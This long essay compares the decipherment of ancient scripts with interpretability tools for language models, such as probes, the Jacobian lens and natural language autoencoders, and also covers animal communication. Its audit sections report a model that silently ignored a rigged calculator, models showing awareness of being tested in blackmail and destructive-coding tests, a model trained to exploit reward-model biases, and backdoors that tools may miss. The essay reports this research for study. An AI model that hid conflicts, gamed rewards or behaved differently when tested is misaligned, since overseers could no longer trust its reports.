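Scribes in southern Iran used Linear Elamite between roughly 2300 and 1900 BC. About 40 inscriptions were known by 2022, nearly twice as many as in 2004. Monuments of King Puzur-Sushinak at Susa carry texts in both Linear Elamite and Akkadian, and scholars have had these as an anchor since the early twentieth century. They used the names of the king and the god Inshushinak to work out the sounds of a few signs, but then made almost no progress for a hundred years.

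New names came from a group of inscribed silver vessels in a private collection. The archaeologist François Desset, who published nine of their texts in 2018, noticed a group of four signs in which the last two were the same. A king of about the right date was called Shilhaha, which would be written *shi-l-ha-ha*. Few names end in a repeated syllable, so this match was a better clue than most four-sign matches would be. Desset then identified another king, Ebarat, and the god Napirisha. The vessels also use stock royal phrases like those in later Elamite inscriptions in cuneiform, which scholars can pronounce and partly understand. Once a few signs had been matched to sounds, these phrases suggested sounds for the rest.

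In 2022 Desset and four colleagues published values for 72 signs, which made up about 96% of the signs written in the surviving texts. They described the script as purely phonetic, with signs for vowels, consonants and syllables but none for whole words. Their work has been disputed since, partly because the origin of the vessels is uncertain. Nobody excavated them under controlled conditions, and laboratory tests can support their age but not show where they came from. Some scholars also doubt that the script had no word signs. Desset has argued that it descends from Proto-Elamite, a script about a thousand years older, but Proto-Elamite specialists such as Jacob Dahl have disputed this. The name readings could be right even if he is wrong about the ancestry. Translation is also difficult because Elamite has no known close relative and many of its words remain obscure.

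### Labelled examples and contrasting prompts

Interpretability researchers can make their own anchors. The labelled examples that train a probe are like a bilingual text that can be as long as the researcher likes, but each probe covers only the property the researcher thought to label. Learning which direction tracks plurals doesn't help much with recognising sarcasm, whereas once Champollion had identified the sign for *l*, it helped him read every word that contained it.

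Comparing pairs of prompts that differ in one respect takes less data. In the toy activations used earlier, *dogs* was (5, 2.5, 1) and *dog* was (4, −3, 1), a difference of (1, 5.5, 0). This doesn't point along the plural direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), because the two words also differed in the strength of the animal direction. Suppose *cats* is (7, 1, 1) and *cat* is (2, −1.5, 1), a difference of (5, 2.5, 0). The average of the two differences is (3, 4, 0), which is five times the plural direction, because the accidental differences cancel out. Researchers found the refusal direction similarly, by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

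Averaging can't remove a difference that all the pairs share. Most English plurals are longer than their singulars, so a direction computed from pairs like these might partly track word length. Adding *mouse*, whose plural is shorter, would help. *Beyond Decodability* (Chrupała, 2026) lists this kind of correlation as one of two weaknesses of ordinary probes. The other is that their scores can't be used to compare directly how much different properties contribute to an activation. Chrupała's alternative, the encoding probe, works in the opposite direction. It predicts the activation from known properties together, such as grammar, vocabulary and speaker identity, so that their contributions can be compared. In tests on text and speech models, grammatical and lexical properties each contributed something that the other did not.

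A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave every word an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict the labels. A probe that was itself a small neural network learned them nearly as well as it learned real parts of speech, so its good score on parts of speech was poor evidence about the language model. A linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum, did much worse on the arbitrary labels, so its success on real parts of speech was better evidence.

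### The output vocabulary and the Jacobian lens

A language model has one built-in anchor. At the last layer, it multiplies the activation by a fixed table of numbers, which gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The table therefore links directions in the final layer to tokens. The logit lens applies the same table to earlier layers, as if a direction meant the same thing throughout the network. This works fairly well in layers near the end and badly in those near the beginning.

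Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in a final activation changes when someone slightly changes each number in an earlier one. For every layer ℓ, the researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts, including the effects on later positions in the text:

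J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

They then multiply an activation h_ℓ by J_ℓ and score the result with the model's output table. In a toy case with two numbers, suppose the output table gives *spider* the direction (1, 0) and *the* the direction (0, 1), and an intermediate activation is (1, 4). The logit lens scores *the* at 4 and *spider* at 1. But if the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers, multiplying by J_ℓ gives (4, 1), and *spider* scores higher. The averaging matters because a single prompt would mix what an activation generally makes the model likely to output with how the model uses it in that prompt.

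In Neuronpedia's online demonstration, *jacobian lens*, the model Qwen is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing any intermediate steps, and the lens is meant to reveal the unwritten step, *spider*. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word *crookedly*, the lens gave *arithmetic* in the earlier layers, then *nine*, then *seven*, none of which appeared in the text the model wrote.

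The researchers also asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped the item's lens direction for another item's. The new item was then among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. Some success was inevitable, because they had built the lens from effects on output. In a more demanding test, they split the model's full representation of each concept into the part that lens directions could describe and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same strength.

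Most of an activation lies outside what the lens describes, and the model does use some of the rest. In one test, the model had to continue a passage where the next word should be an adjective. It supplied a suitable word, but *adjective* never appeared in the lens output. When the researchers asked the model which part of speech would come next, *adjective* appeared at three positions in the same passage. Routine processing seems to bypass the vocabulary that the lens reads, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit could do the same if training had reinforced it enough. If a word doesn't appear in the lens output, that is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the idea.

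The lens has other limitations. It names only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without their relations, so it doesn't solve David Chalmers's problem with "kill" and "humans". Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and even later ones sometimes make no sense. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, computes a separate table for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests it recovered intermediate steps more reliably, but they call the result preliminary.

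Gurnee and colleagues also conclude, more broadly, that these representations resemble the "global workspace" that, in one theory of the brain, makes information available for report and reasoning. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that any model that solves a problem in several steps must keep the intermediate results somewhere, so we should expect it to have some form of working memory. Finding *spider* is evidence of working memory, but the claim about a workspace also needs the evidence from swaps and suppression.

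### Natural language autoencoders, step by step

The Jacobian lens gives a list of words, and a natural language autoencoder gives several paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published the method in May. It uses three copies of one language model, the first of which stays unchanged:

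1. The unchanged copy reads some text, and the researchers take one activation from a middle or late layer.
2. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives that activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
4. The researchers measure the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. They train the reconstructor to reduce it directly, and train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions.

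The team measures reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained. To calculate it, they divide the reconstruction error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. If the average guess has an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction has an error of 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the reconstructions from text missed 20 to 40% of the variance in the activations.

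A description can score well without being true, or even being in English. The two trained copies could develop a private code in which *banana* stood for French grammar, and reconstruction would be just as good. As in the permutation argument, good reconstruction can't rule this out. The anchor comes from how the training starts. Both copies can already use English, and before the reinforcement learning, the researchers train them on text summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the point where each text stopped. A penalty also discourages large changes in how the verbalizer writes. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved.

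To look for a private code in the finished versions, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words, which is good evidence against a code. The summaries still had an influence, though. They were one model's guesses about another, and the researchers say the summaries introduce unknown biases.

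### Evaluations and audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks where they knew what information an activation should contain. Scores rose during training on all three Claude models they tried, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the version for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, which suggests that most of its ability there came from the initial summaries. The descriptions also agreed well with sparse autoencoder features.

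The audits provide more persuasive cases. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and in one transcript before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, then searched the training data and found such examples. The descriptions had led to a prediction about the training data, which the researchers could check without trusting the autoencoder.

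In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. A separate method that traces the influence of features supported this.

The researchers also looked for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model represents its situation as a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of it in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned that it might be in a test, and on 26% of problems in a programming benchmark. The rate was below 1% for ordinary use of the Claude website. Nobody can observe what the model took its situation to be, so the researchers checked whether the rate changed as expected. It rose when they added a direction computed from two contrasting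 prompts, one of which said that the model was being tested, and fell when they subtracted it. More realistic versions of the tests gave equal or lower rates.

Those checks support comparisons between tests, but not the percentages themselves. The researchers flagged a transcript if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test, and sampling a different number would have given a different rate. The measure also flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions because they were conversations about designing evaluations. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the autoencoder found awareness of being tested less often than the model openly expressed it.

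In an auditing game, AI agents had to find the hidden motive behind a model's odd behaviour, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Researchers had trained the model to please reward models, the systems that score answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. Without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder found this motive in only 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools. Success also depended on the layer, since autoencoders trained on a later one yielded references to some of the individual biases but not to the reward models behind them.

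### Invented details

Natural language autoencoders sometimes describe details that aren't in the text. For a prompt about a rhyming couplet, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which the prompt did not contain. For a text about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. These false details usually fit the general subject, and claims about the theme are right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring positions are also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

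The reconstructor helps only a little to tell true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to settle individual cases. These checks also concern claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text, and there is no such text for checking a claim that the model is planning something. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it could infer a likely plan from a few cues in the activation even if the original model had not inferred one.

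Compute also limits the method. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every position in a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. A probe or the Jacobian lens needs far less compute.

Even so, Anthropic now relies more on such methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the company's interpretability team had moved from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how networks work to research that could help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output catches less. The team judges that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, but that the tools, which Anthropic already uses in monitoring, are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. That seems about right, given the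 invented details and the failed audits.

### How anchors mislead

Athanasius Kircher, a seventeenth-century Jesuit scholar, had some anchors for hieroglyphs. Horapollo, an author of late antiquity, had recorded that a goose could stand for "son" and a vulture for "mother". Both readings are correct, but Horapollo explained them by legends about the birds. The actual reason is that the Egyptian word for each bird shared consonants with the word the sign stood for. Kircher took the legends as the model for the whole script and read every sign as a symbol of hidden wisdom. He interpreted a cartouche that spelled the name of King Apries as a sentence about obtaining the blessings of Osiris and the Nile through sacred ceremonies. His more useful work helped to establish the study of Coptic in Europe, on which Champollion later depended.

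The mistake was to extend the wrong relation from a few signs to all of them. Natural language autoencoders carry a similar risk, because the verbalizer writes a fluent description of whatever activation it receives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with an implanted backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it. The verbalizer's description of such an activation would probably still be fluent.

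Linear A shows that anchors can be correct and still not be enough to decipher a script. The sound values carried back from Linear B are probably mostly right. They turn one Linear A word into *pa-i-to*, the same spelling of Phaistos that Ventris found in Linear B. But a place name doesn't identify a language. Once people can pronounce the words, they can look for similar ones in any language they know, and they have been making proposals for over half a century, including the Semitic reading announced in June 2026. Similarly, a list of tokens from the Jacobian lens can give a researcher recognisable words without explaining what the model is doing with them.

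Probes have a different weakness, because a correct label may have no bearing on what the network does. Chen (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used sparse autoencoders to find features in two language models whose activation differed between correct and incorrect answers. Some of these features tracked incorrectness but not uncertainty. The difference in their activation was statistically significant, yet suppressing most of them hardly changed the models' accuracy. Suppressing features that tracked only uncertainty severely reduced it. The incorrectness features might still affect something other than accuracy, or other features might have compensated for their loss. But a researcher who had seen only the correlation could easily have concluded that the incorrectness features caused the wrong answers.

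Whether this matters depends on how the researcher will use the reading. Chen found that just three features, which tracked both uncertainty and incorrectness, could predict whether an answer was right. Answering only the 53% of questions where these features indicated a good chance of success raised accuracy from 62% to 81%. Predicting errors this way requires only a reliable correlation, but explaining the model's behaviour requires evidence that the model uses the information.

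## Matching two systems without a bilingual text

Jean-François Champollion started from royal names and Michael Ventris from the names of Cretan towns. A decipherer without such a starting point may still have plenty of text in a known language and some in an unknown script. They can then look for the mapping that makes the unknown texts most resemble the known language. Codebreakers solve simple ciphers this way, for example by guessing that the most common sign stands for *e*. This method works only if the right mapping fits clearly better than all the wrong ones, which depends on how much text there is.

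### How much text is enough

In a simple substitution cipher, the writer replaces each letter of the alphabet with another one throughout. The message XYX could then be *eye*, *did* or *mum*, and nothing in it shows which. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how long a message must be before only one sensible solution is likely to remain. He called this length the unicity distance:

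U = H(K) ÷ D

H(K) is the entropy of the key. If all keys are equally likely, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible keys. D is the redundancy per letter, which is the information a letter could carry if every sequence were allowed minus the information it carries in real text.

There are 26! ways to rearrange the English alphabet, so H(K) = log₂ 26! = 88.4 bits. A letter picked at random carries log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits, but a letter in English text carries only about 1.5 bits because the surrounding letters make it fairly predictable. D is the difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, so the unicity distance is 88.4 ÷ 3.2, or about 28 letters.

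The formula works because a wrong key turns the message into something close to random letters, and the chance that *n* random letters make sensible English is about 2^(−3.2n). With 2^88.4 possible keys, a 20-letter message should have about 22 million wrong but sensible solutions. For a 40-letter message, the chance of even one is less than one in 800 billion.

Ancient scripts are less tidy than this cipher. Suppose a scribe wrote English with 60 signs, each of which could stand for any letter, even one that another sign already stood for. The key then assigns one of 26 letters to each of the 60 signs, which takes 60 × 4.7 = 282 bits.

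Optional vowels reduce the redundancy instead. About 38% of the letters in English text are vowels. If the scribe leaves out half of them at random, 100 letters of text shrink to 81 signs. Those signs carry the 150 bits of the text and up to 38 more, one for each vowel the scribe chose to write or omit. That is 2.3 bits per sign, so the redundancy falls from 3.2 to about 2.4.

| Writing system | Key (bits) | Redundancy per sign (bits) | Signs needed |
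|---|---|---|---|
| One sign per letter | 88.4 | 3.2 | 28 |
| 60 signs, several per letter | 282 | 3.2 | 88 |
| One sign per letter, half the vowels omitted | 88.4 | 2.4 | 37 |
| 60 signs and half the vowels omitted | 282 | 2.4 | 118 |

A decipherer can make up for a larger key by finding more text. Flexible spelling rules are more dangerous, because if they use up all the redundancy, no amount of text will be enough. The relaxed Sanskrit rules that made most of SIGIL's invented inscriptions "readable" allowed a lot of this flexibility.

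Shannon's estimate assumes that the decipherer knows the language. If it could be any of 1,000 well-documented languages, the key grows by only log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, and the decipherer needs about three more letters of text. But if the language is not among them, the decipherer cannot tell sense from nonsense. Someone who knows only a related language can use part of the redundancy and will need more text. The formula also doesn't measure how hard it is to find the right key.

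### Decipherment by algorithm

Scholars deciphered Ugaritic, an ancient Semitic language written in a cuneiform alphabet, around 1930. In 2010 Benjamin Snyder, Regina Barzilay and Kevin Knight wrote a program that repeated part of the work by comparing Ugaritic with Hebrew. The two languages share many cognates, words inherited from a common ancestor, like English *father* and German *Vater*. The program matched 29 of the 30 Ugaritic letters with their Hebrew counterparts and found the right Hebrew cognate for about 60% of the Ugaritic words that had one.

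The researchers had given the earlier system Hebrew as the language to compare, along with a list of Hebrew stems, prefixes and endings, and had already divided every Hebrew word into these parts. *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (Luo, Cao and Barzilay, 2019) raised the score from 60.4% to 65.9% without this grammatical information.

Their program alternates between spelling and matching. A neural network first learns to turn words of the lost language into words of the known one, training on the program's current guesses at matching word pairs. The program then counts the letters it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the network's spelling into each known word. Suppose the network spells a Linear B word as *konoso*. That spelling is two changes away from *knosos* and four from *amnisos*, so Knossos is the closer match. A standard optimisation method picks the set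 of pairs with the fewest total changes, without using any word twice, and the network trains again on those pairs.

The program was also the first to match Linear B words to Greek automatically. The researchers took 919 pairs of Linear B and Greek words from a published lexicon and gave the program the words in each language without the pairing. It matched 84.7% correctly. In a harder test, meant to resemble Ventris's use of place names, they kept all 919 Linear B words but only 455 Greek proper names, so about half of the Linear B words had no partner. The program correctly matched 67.3% of the words that had one.

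This is far better than guessing, but the program started with several advantages. The researchers supplied Greek as the related language. Scholars had already divided the texts into words and settled the list of signs. Every Greek name on the program's list had a match in Linear B, because the list came from a lexicon that could be compiled only after the decipherment. The researchers also set the program to favor matches of about two Greek letters per sign. Built-in assumptions like this were essential on Ugaritic too, where accuracy fell to zero without the penalty for matching letters out of order and to 8.6% without the step that matches all the words together.

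In 2021 Luo and other colleagues removed two of these advantages. Their new program could handle texts without complete word divisions, and it estimated which known language was closest. It correctly identified relatives of Gothic and Ugaritic. For Iberian, an undeciphered language of ancient Spain, it found no strong evidence of a relationship with Basque, which agrees with the view of most specialists. No program has yet produced an accepted decipherment of a language that scholars could not already read.

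### Translation by aligning word vectors

Modern languages have much more text, and with enough of it a program can align whole vocabularies without comparing spellings. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Could Finally Let Us Talk with Animals* recounts how two research groups found ways in 2017 to translate between languages without bilingual text. A program first learns word vectors for each language separately, then looks for a rotation that aligns one set with the other.

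In a toy version, the English vectors are *mother* (4, 0), *daughter* (4, 2) and *boat* (0, 1). Another language has three unknown words at (0, 4), (−2, 4) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn anticlockwise moves each English point onto an unknown word's point, so the first unknown word should mean *mother*, the second *daughter* and the third *boat*. No other rotation fits. If the English points had formed an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, three rotations would have fitted equally well, as in the permutation argument.

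To find the rotation without known pairs, one of the groups trained a second network to tell rotated English vectors from vectors of the other language, and adjusted the rotation until the network could no longer tell them apart. The program then took words that were each other's nearest neighbours as a provisional dictionary and used it to improve the rotation. The method worked well for pairs like English and French. But in 2018 Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić found that it did much worse when the languages were less alike or the texts came from different subject areas.

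Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Earth Species Project, hopes to extend the idea to animals. He told Scientific American that a "hidden underlying structure" seems to unite human languages, and that he wouldn't be surprised to find expressions for "grief", "mother" or "hungry" across species. Sceptics quoted in the same article worry that trying to translate animal communication may distort it. The 2018 results also give reason for caution, because whales differ from English speakers much more than Finns do and have different things to communicate about.

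### A theory of when it should work

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask when translation without paired examples is possible in principle. They define a correct translation as one that a mermaid fluent in both English and whale would give. If the whales discussed something English has no words for, she might have to say "(something about echolocation)".

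One method for translating whale communication assumes access to a prior, a model that scores how plausible an English sentence would be as a translation from whale. A language model with a suitable prompt might serve as this prior. The method then chooses the translator whose output is most plausible overall. It doesn't assume that whales talk about the same things as people.

This can work because a mistranslation that looks harmless in one sentence usually causes problems in another. In the paper's example, a whale says that it has come back from the reef, and then that there were a lot of sea turtles there. A bad translator might turn *reef* into *ocean basin*. The first sentence would still be plausible, but the second would not, because turtles don't live at the bottom of the deep ocean. The whole passage becomes less likely if the translator makes this substitution throughout, and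 incoherent if it does so only once. GPT-3 gave the correct version about 10,000 times the probability of the incoherent one.

The paper has two mathematical models. In one, a language consists of statements about which things are related, such as "sharks eat salmon". Given three Welsh sentences about fish, a reader could work out that *siarc* means *shark*, because it is the only word that appears twice in one sentence and the corresponding English sentence is "sharks eat sharks". With high probability, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most a constant multiple of

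log n ÷ (α²d) + (1 ÷ α) × √(r log n ÷ m)

Here *n* is the number of things English can mention, *r* is the number the other language can mention, *d* is the average number of relations per thing, and *m* is the number of sentences collected. The agreement between the two languages about which relations hold is α, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Collecting four times as many sentences halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged. More relations per thing make the first term smaller, so a richer language is, surprisingly, easier to translate. If agreement drops by half, the first term becomes four times as large, and only four times as many relations per thing would offset that.

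The other model makes no assumption about the structure of the source language, only that some texts are nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". The error is at most a constant multiple of

log |Θ| ÷ (α × min(m, |T|))

|Θ| is the number of possible translators, |T| is the number of different texts in the source language, and α is now the share of texts that both languages exclude as nonsense. This closely resembles Shannon's formula. The logarithm corresponds to the entropy of the key, and shared nonsense does the work of redundancy, since it is what exposes wrong translators.

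As a rough estimate, if each of the 143 coda combinations that sperm whales use frequently could mean any of 1,000 English phrases, the logarithm is 143 × log₂ 1,000, or about 1,400 bits. If both languages exclude a tenth of texts as nonsense, researchers would need well over 14,000 texts, because the formula's constant raises the number. The 2024 study that described those combinations used 8,719 codas, and a text would normally be a sequence of several codas. More recordings would help only until researchers had heard everything whales say, since the formula uses the smaller of *m* and |T|.

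The theory also depends on assumptions that whales may break:

- **The source is already text.** Goldwasser and colleagues start from written symbols. Biologists still disagree about the units of codas, and a gradual drift in duration may not divide into symbols at all.
- **Different texts have different translations.** If whales vary a coda without changing what it conveys, a one-to-one translator is the wrong kind of mapping. The paper sketches an extension for translations that lose information.
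- **The prior allows the true translations.** People wrote the text that language models learn from. If whales communicate about something people have never thought of, the model may give the correct translation almost no chance.
- **The language is complex enough.** In the model of related things, meanings also have to combine from parts. Researchers have found features that combine in codas, but they don't know whether the meanings do.

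Complexity is the most doubtful of these. If codas mainly signal identity or keep a group together, even a large set of recordings may contain few statements whose plausibility anyone could check. Goldwasser and colleagues tested their formulas only on randomly generated languages and describe the work as a first step.

### Translating between networks

Neural networks are much easier to match. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a whole text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models' embeddings of the same sentence usually look unrelated. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings from one model to another without any paired examples.

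Their program, vec2vec, converts both models' embeddings into a shared format and back. During training, other networks try to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, much as in the work on word vectors. The program also has to meet three conditions:

- An embedding converted to the shared format and back must come out nearly unchanged.
- An embedding translated into the other model's format and back must return to where it started.
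- Texts that were close together before translation must still be close together afterwards.

In the main test, the researchers translated an embedding and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine embeddings came from the same text. It did in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. For one pair, accuracy was 1% when the program had 10,000 embeddings from the source model, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with a million. As with Shannon's ciphers, the method seems to hardly work below a certain amount of data.

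The method was less reliable outside these conditions. It was trained on questions people had asked and answers from Wikipedia, and when it was tested on medical records, accuracy for models built on different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. Training was also unstable. Only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within the time allowed for one pair of unrelated models, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. The researchers kept the best of several runs, but someone with no correct pairs to check against would need another way to identify the best run. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), attempts the same task with linear transformations, a simpler kind of mapping.

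These models have far more in common than whales and people do. They all learned from human text, and both sets of embeddings came from the same collection, though from different passages. The result shows that matching without pairs is possible when the two systems have a great deal in common.

### Do models converge?

Jha and colleagues took inspiration from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the broader proposal that networks trained on different data, even images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, matching two networks should get easier as models improve.

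Their main evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model placed nearest to it, and the ten other captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. They then counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten images. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Wider models have longer activation vectors, which raises some scores by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so their best score is more likely to be high by chance.

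To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the captions to break their pairing with the images, recalculating the best score each time. They set a threshold at a high value among the shuffled scores and measured how far the real score exceeded it. If the real score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.30, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.14.

The paper compared 204 pairs of vision and language models. After correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a global measure, which compares the similarities between all the items at once. For a measure of shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The paper concluded that models are becoming more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in the distances between them.

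However, the ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 items are the closest 1%, which may include anything on roughly the same subject. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection to 15 million items, and the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A vision model's nearest neighbour for a picture of a car might now be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. The overlap was still about 800 times the chance level, and it remained stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. So the models group items into similar broad categories but organise the details differently.

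Later papers disagree about whether the agreement is only local. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, connected all the items into a single network with the shortest possible total link length, and found that models increasingly agree on these links too. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this agreement is also mostly local.

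Shi and colleagues also questioned the correction. The global measure's chance level differs between layers, and correcting the best score over all layers can subtract too much from larger models. In one family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, the correction did not reverse the trend. Local agreement on broad categories is therefore well supported, but global convergence remains an open question.

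### What a match leaves unread

If epigraphers had a perfect table of equivalences between Linear A and another undeciphered script, they could study the two sets of inscriptions together, but they still couldn't read either. Similarly, a match between two networks shows that an item in one plays the same part as an item in the other, and the match would be just as good if nobody knew what either item represented.

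Jha and colleagues extracted readable information from translated embeddings, including diseases from medical records and the subjects of company emails. This was possible because they could put any text into the second model. To find out whether a translated embedding concerned a certain disease, they embedded the disease's name with that model and measured how close the two embeddings were. The meaning came from the known name, and the translation only made the embeddings comparable.

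Matching is therefore most useful when researchers already understand one of the models. They could label its features carefully once and transfer the labels to other models, along with any mistakes. Because agreement is weaker on details, a broad label such as "medicine" should transfer more reliably than one for a particular drug interaction.

Even without labels, a feature that appears in several independently trained models is less likely to be an accident of one training run. But the models may share it because they learned from the same flawed text, or only appear to share it because the similarity measure is too loose. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a criterion for what determines a representation's content, researchers risk mistaking a spurious correlation for genuine representation. Pierucci and colleagues raise the possibility that two models might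 converge on a distinction for which people have no adequate description. Researchers could then match the feature perfectly across both models without having a name for it.

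## Inferring meaning from the context of use

Researchers who don't know what a word or call means can still study when and where it appears. If a word always appears beside a picture of figs and a number, it probably has something to do with figs. Similarly, a call that monkeys make only when a leopard is near is probably related to the leopard. Such evidence seldom gives a translation, but it can rule out most possible meanings before anyone attempts one.

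### Totals on accounting tablets

Linear A is well suited to this method because about 90% of the inscriptions are administrative records on clay. The scribes used picture-like signs for goods such as grain, figs and wine, and wrote amounts in a decimal system that scholars can read. Vertical strokes are units, horizontal strokes or dots are tens, and circles are hundreds.

*Minoan Tablets from Hagia Triada* names the parts of these lists by what they do. A "transaction-sign" shows what kind of business the tablet records. The entries below it could be goods, people or places. Some lists end with a "total-sign" and a number, which equals the sum of the entries wherever all of them survive. The usual word for the total reads *ku-ro* if its signs are given their Linear B sound values.

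The tablet known as HT 104 has three entries, two of which include a fraction sign that scholars label J. The entries are 45 J, 20 J and 29, and the total is 95. Corazza, Ferrara and colleagues (2020), in *The mathematical values of fraction signs in the Linear A script*, use the sum to find the value of J:

45 + J + 20 + J + 29 = 95

94 + 2J = 95

J = ½

One sum can support both the meaning of the last word and the value of J without circular reasoning. J is a fraction smaller than 1, so two Js can add up to a whole number only if each is a half. If the last word means "total" and the total is a whole number, that number has to be 95. A tablet that ended in 60 would have counted against the reading. The second J is damaged, though, and the sum works only if no other fraction sign followed it.

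Two other inscriptions support reading J as ½ without using the word for a total. On a tablet from Petras, 72 people appear with 36 units of grain, or half a unit each. Another entry on the same tablet has 26 J units and a damaged number of people that begins with 50. At the same rate, 26½ units would go with 53 people, which fits what survives. The second inscription is the series 1, 1 J, 2 E, 3 E F, scratched into wall plaster. If J is ½, E is ¼ and F is ⅛, the series is 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.375, and each number is 1.5 times the one before.

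Corazza and colleagues warn that every Linear A inscription with totals of this kind has some problem of reading or arithmetic. Scholars therefore have to allow for damage and scribes' mistakes, and the more they allow for, the less a matching sum proves. Even a matching sum doesn't show whether the word means "total", "altogether" or "all delivered", or what language it belongs to.

Linear B scholars could check in the same way the word for "total" that Kober studied. *Linear Script B* describes lists in which each name is followed by the sign for a man and the number 1, and the total gives the number of men. On one large tablet from Knossos, the word for "total" appears on lines 11, 19 and 24, each time at the end of a paragraph. Anyone who thought the word marked the end of a tablet could have seen the mistake there, without knowing how to pronounce it.

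### What bonobos are doing when they call

Biologists have to record the circumstances of a call themselves, since no pictures accompany it. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, did this on an unusually large scale in a reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to The New York Times (2025), Mélissa Berthet made 400 hours of recordings and completed a checklist of 336 items for every call. The items included what the caller was doing, whether another group was nearby, and what the caller and its audience started, continued or stopped doing in the two minutes after the call.

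The team treated the circumstances that accompanied a call as its meaning. Berthet explains in ScienceAlert's *bonobo communication reveals a stunning kinship to human speech* that if a caller always starts travelling after making a particular call, the call probably means "I will travel".

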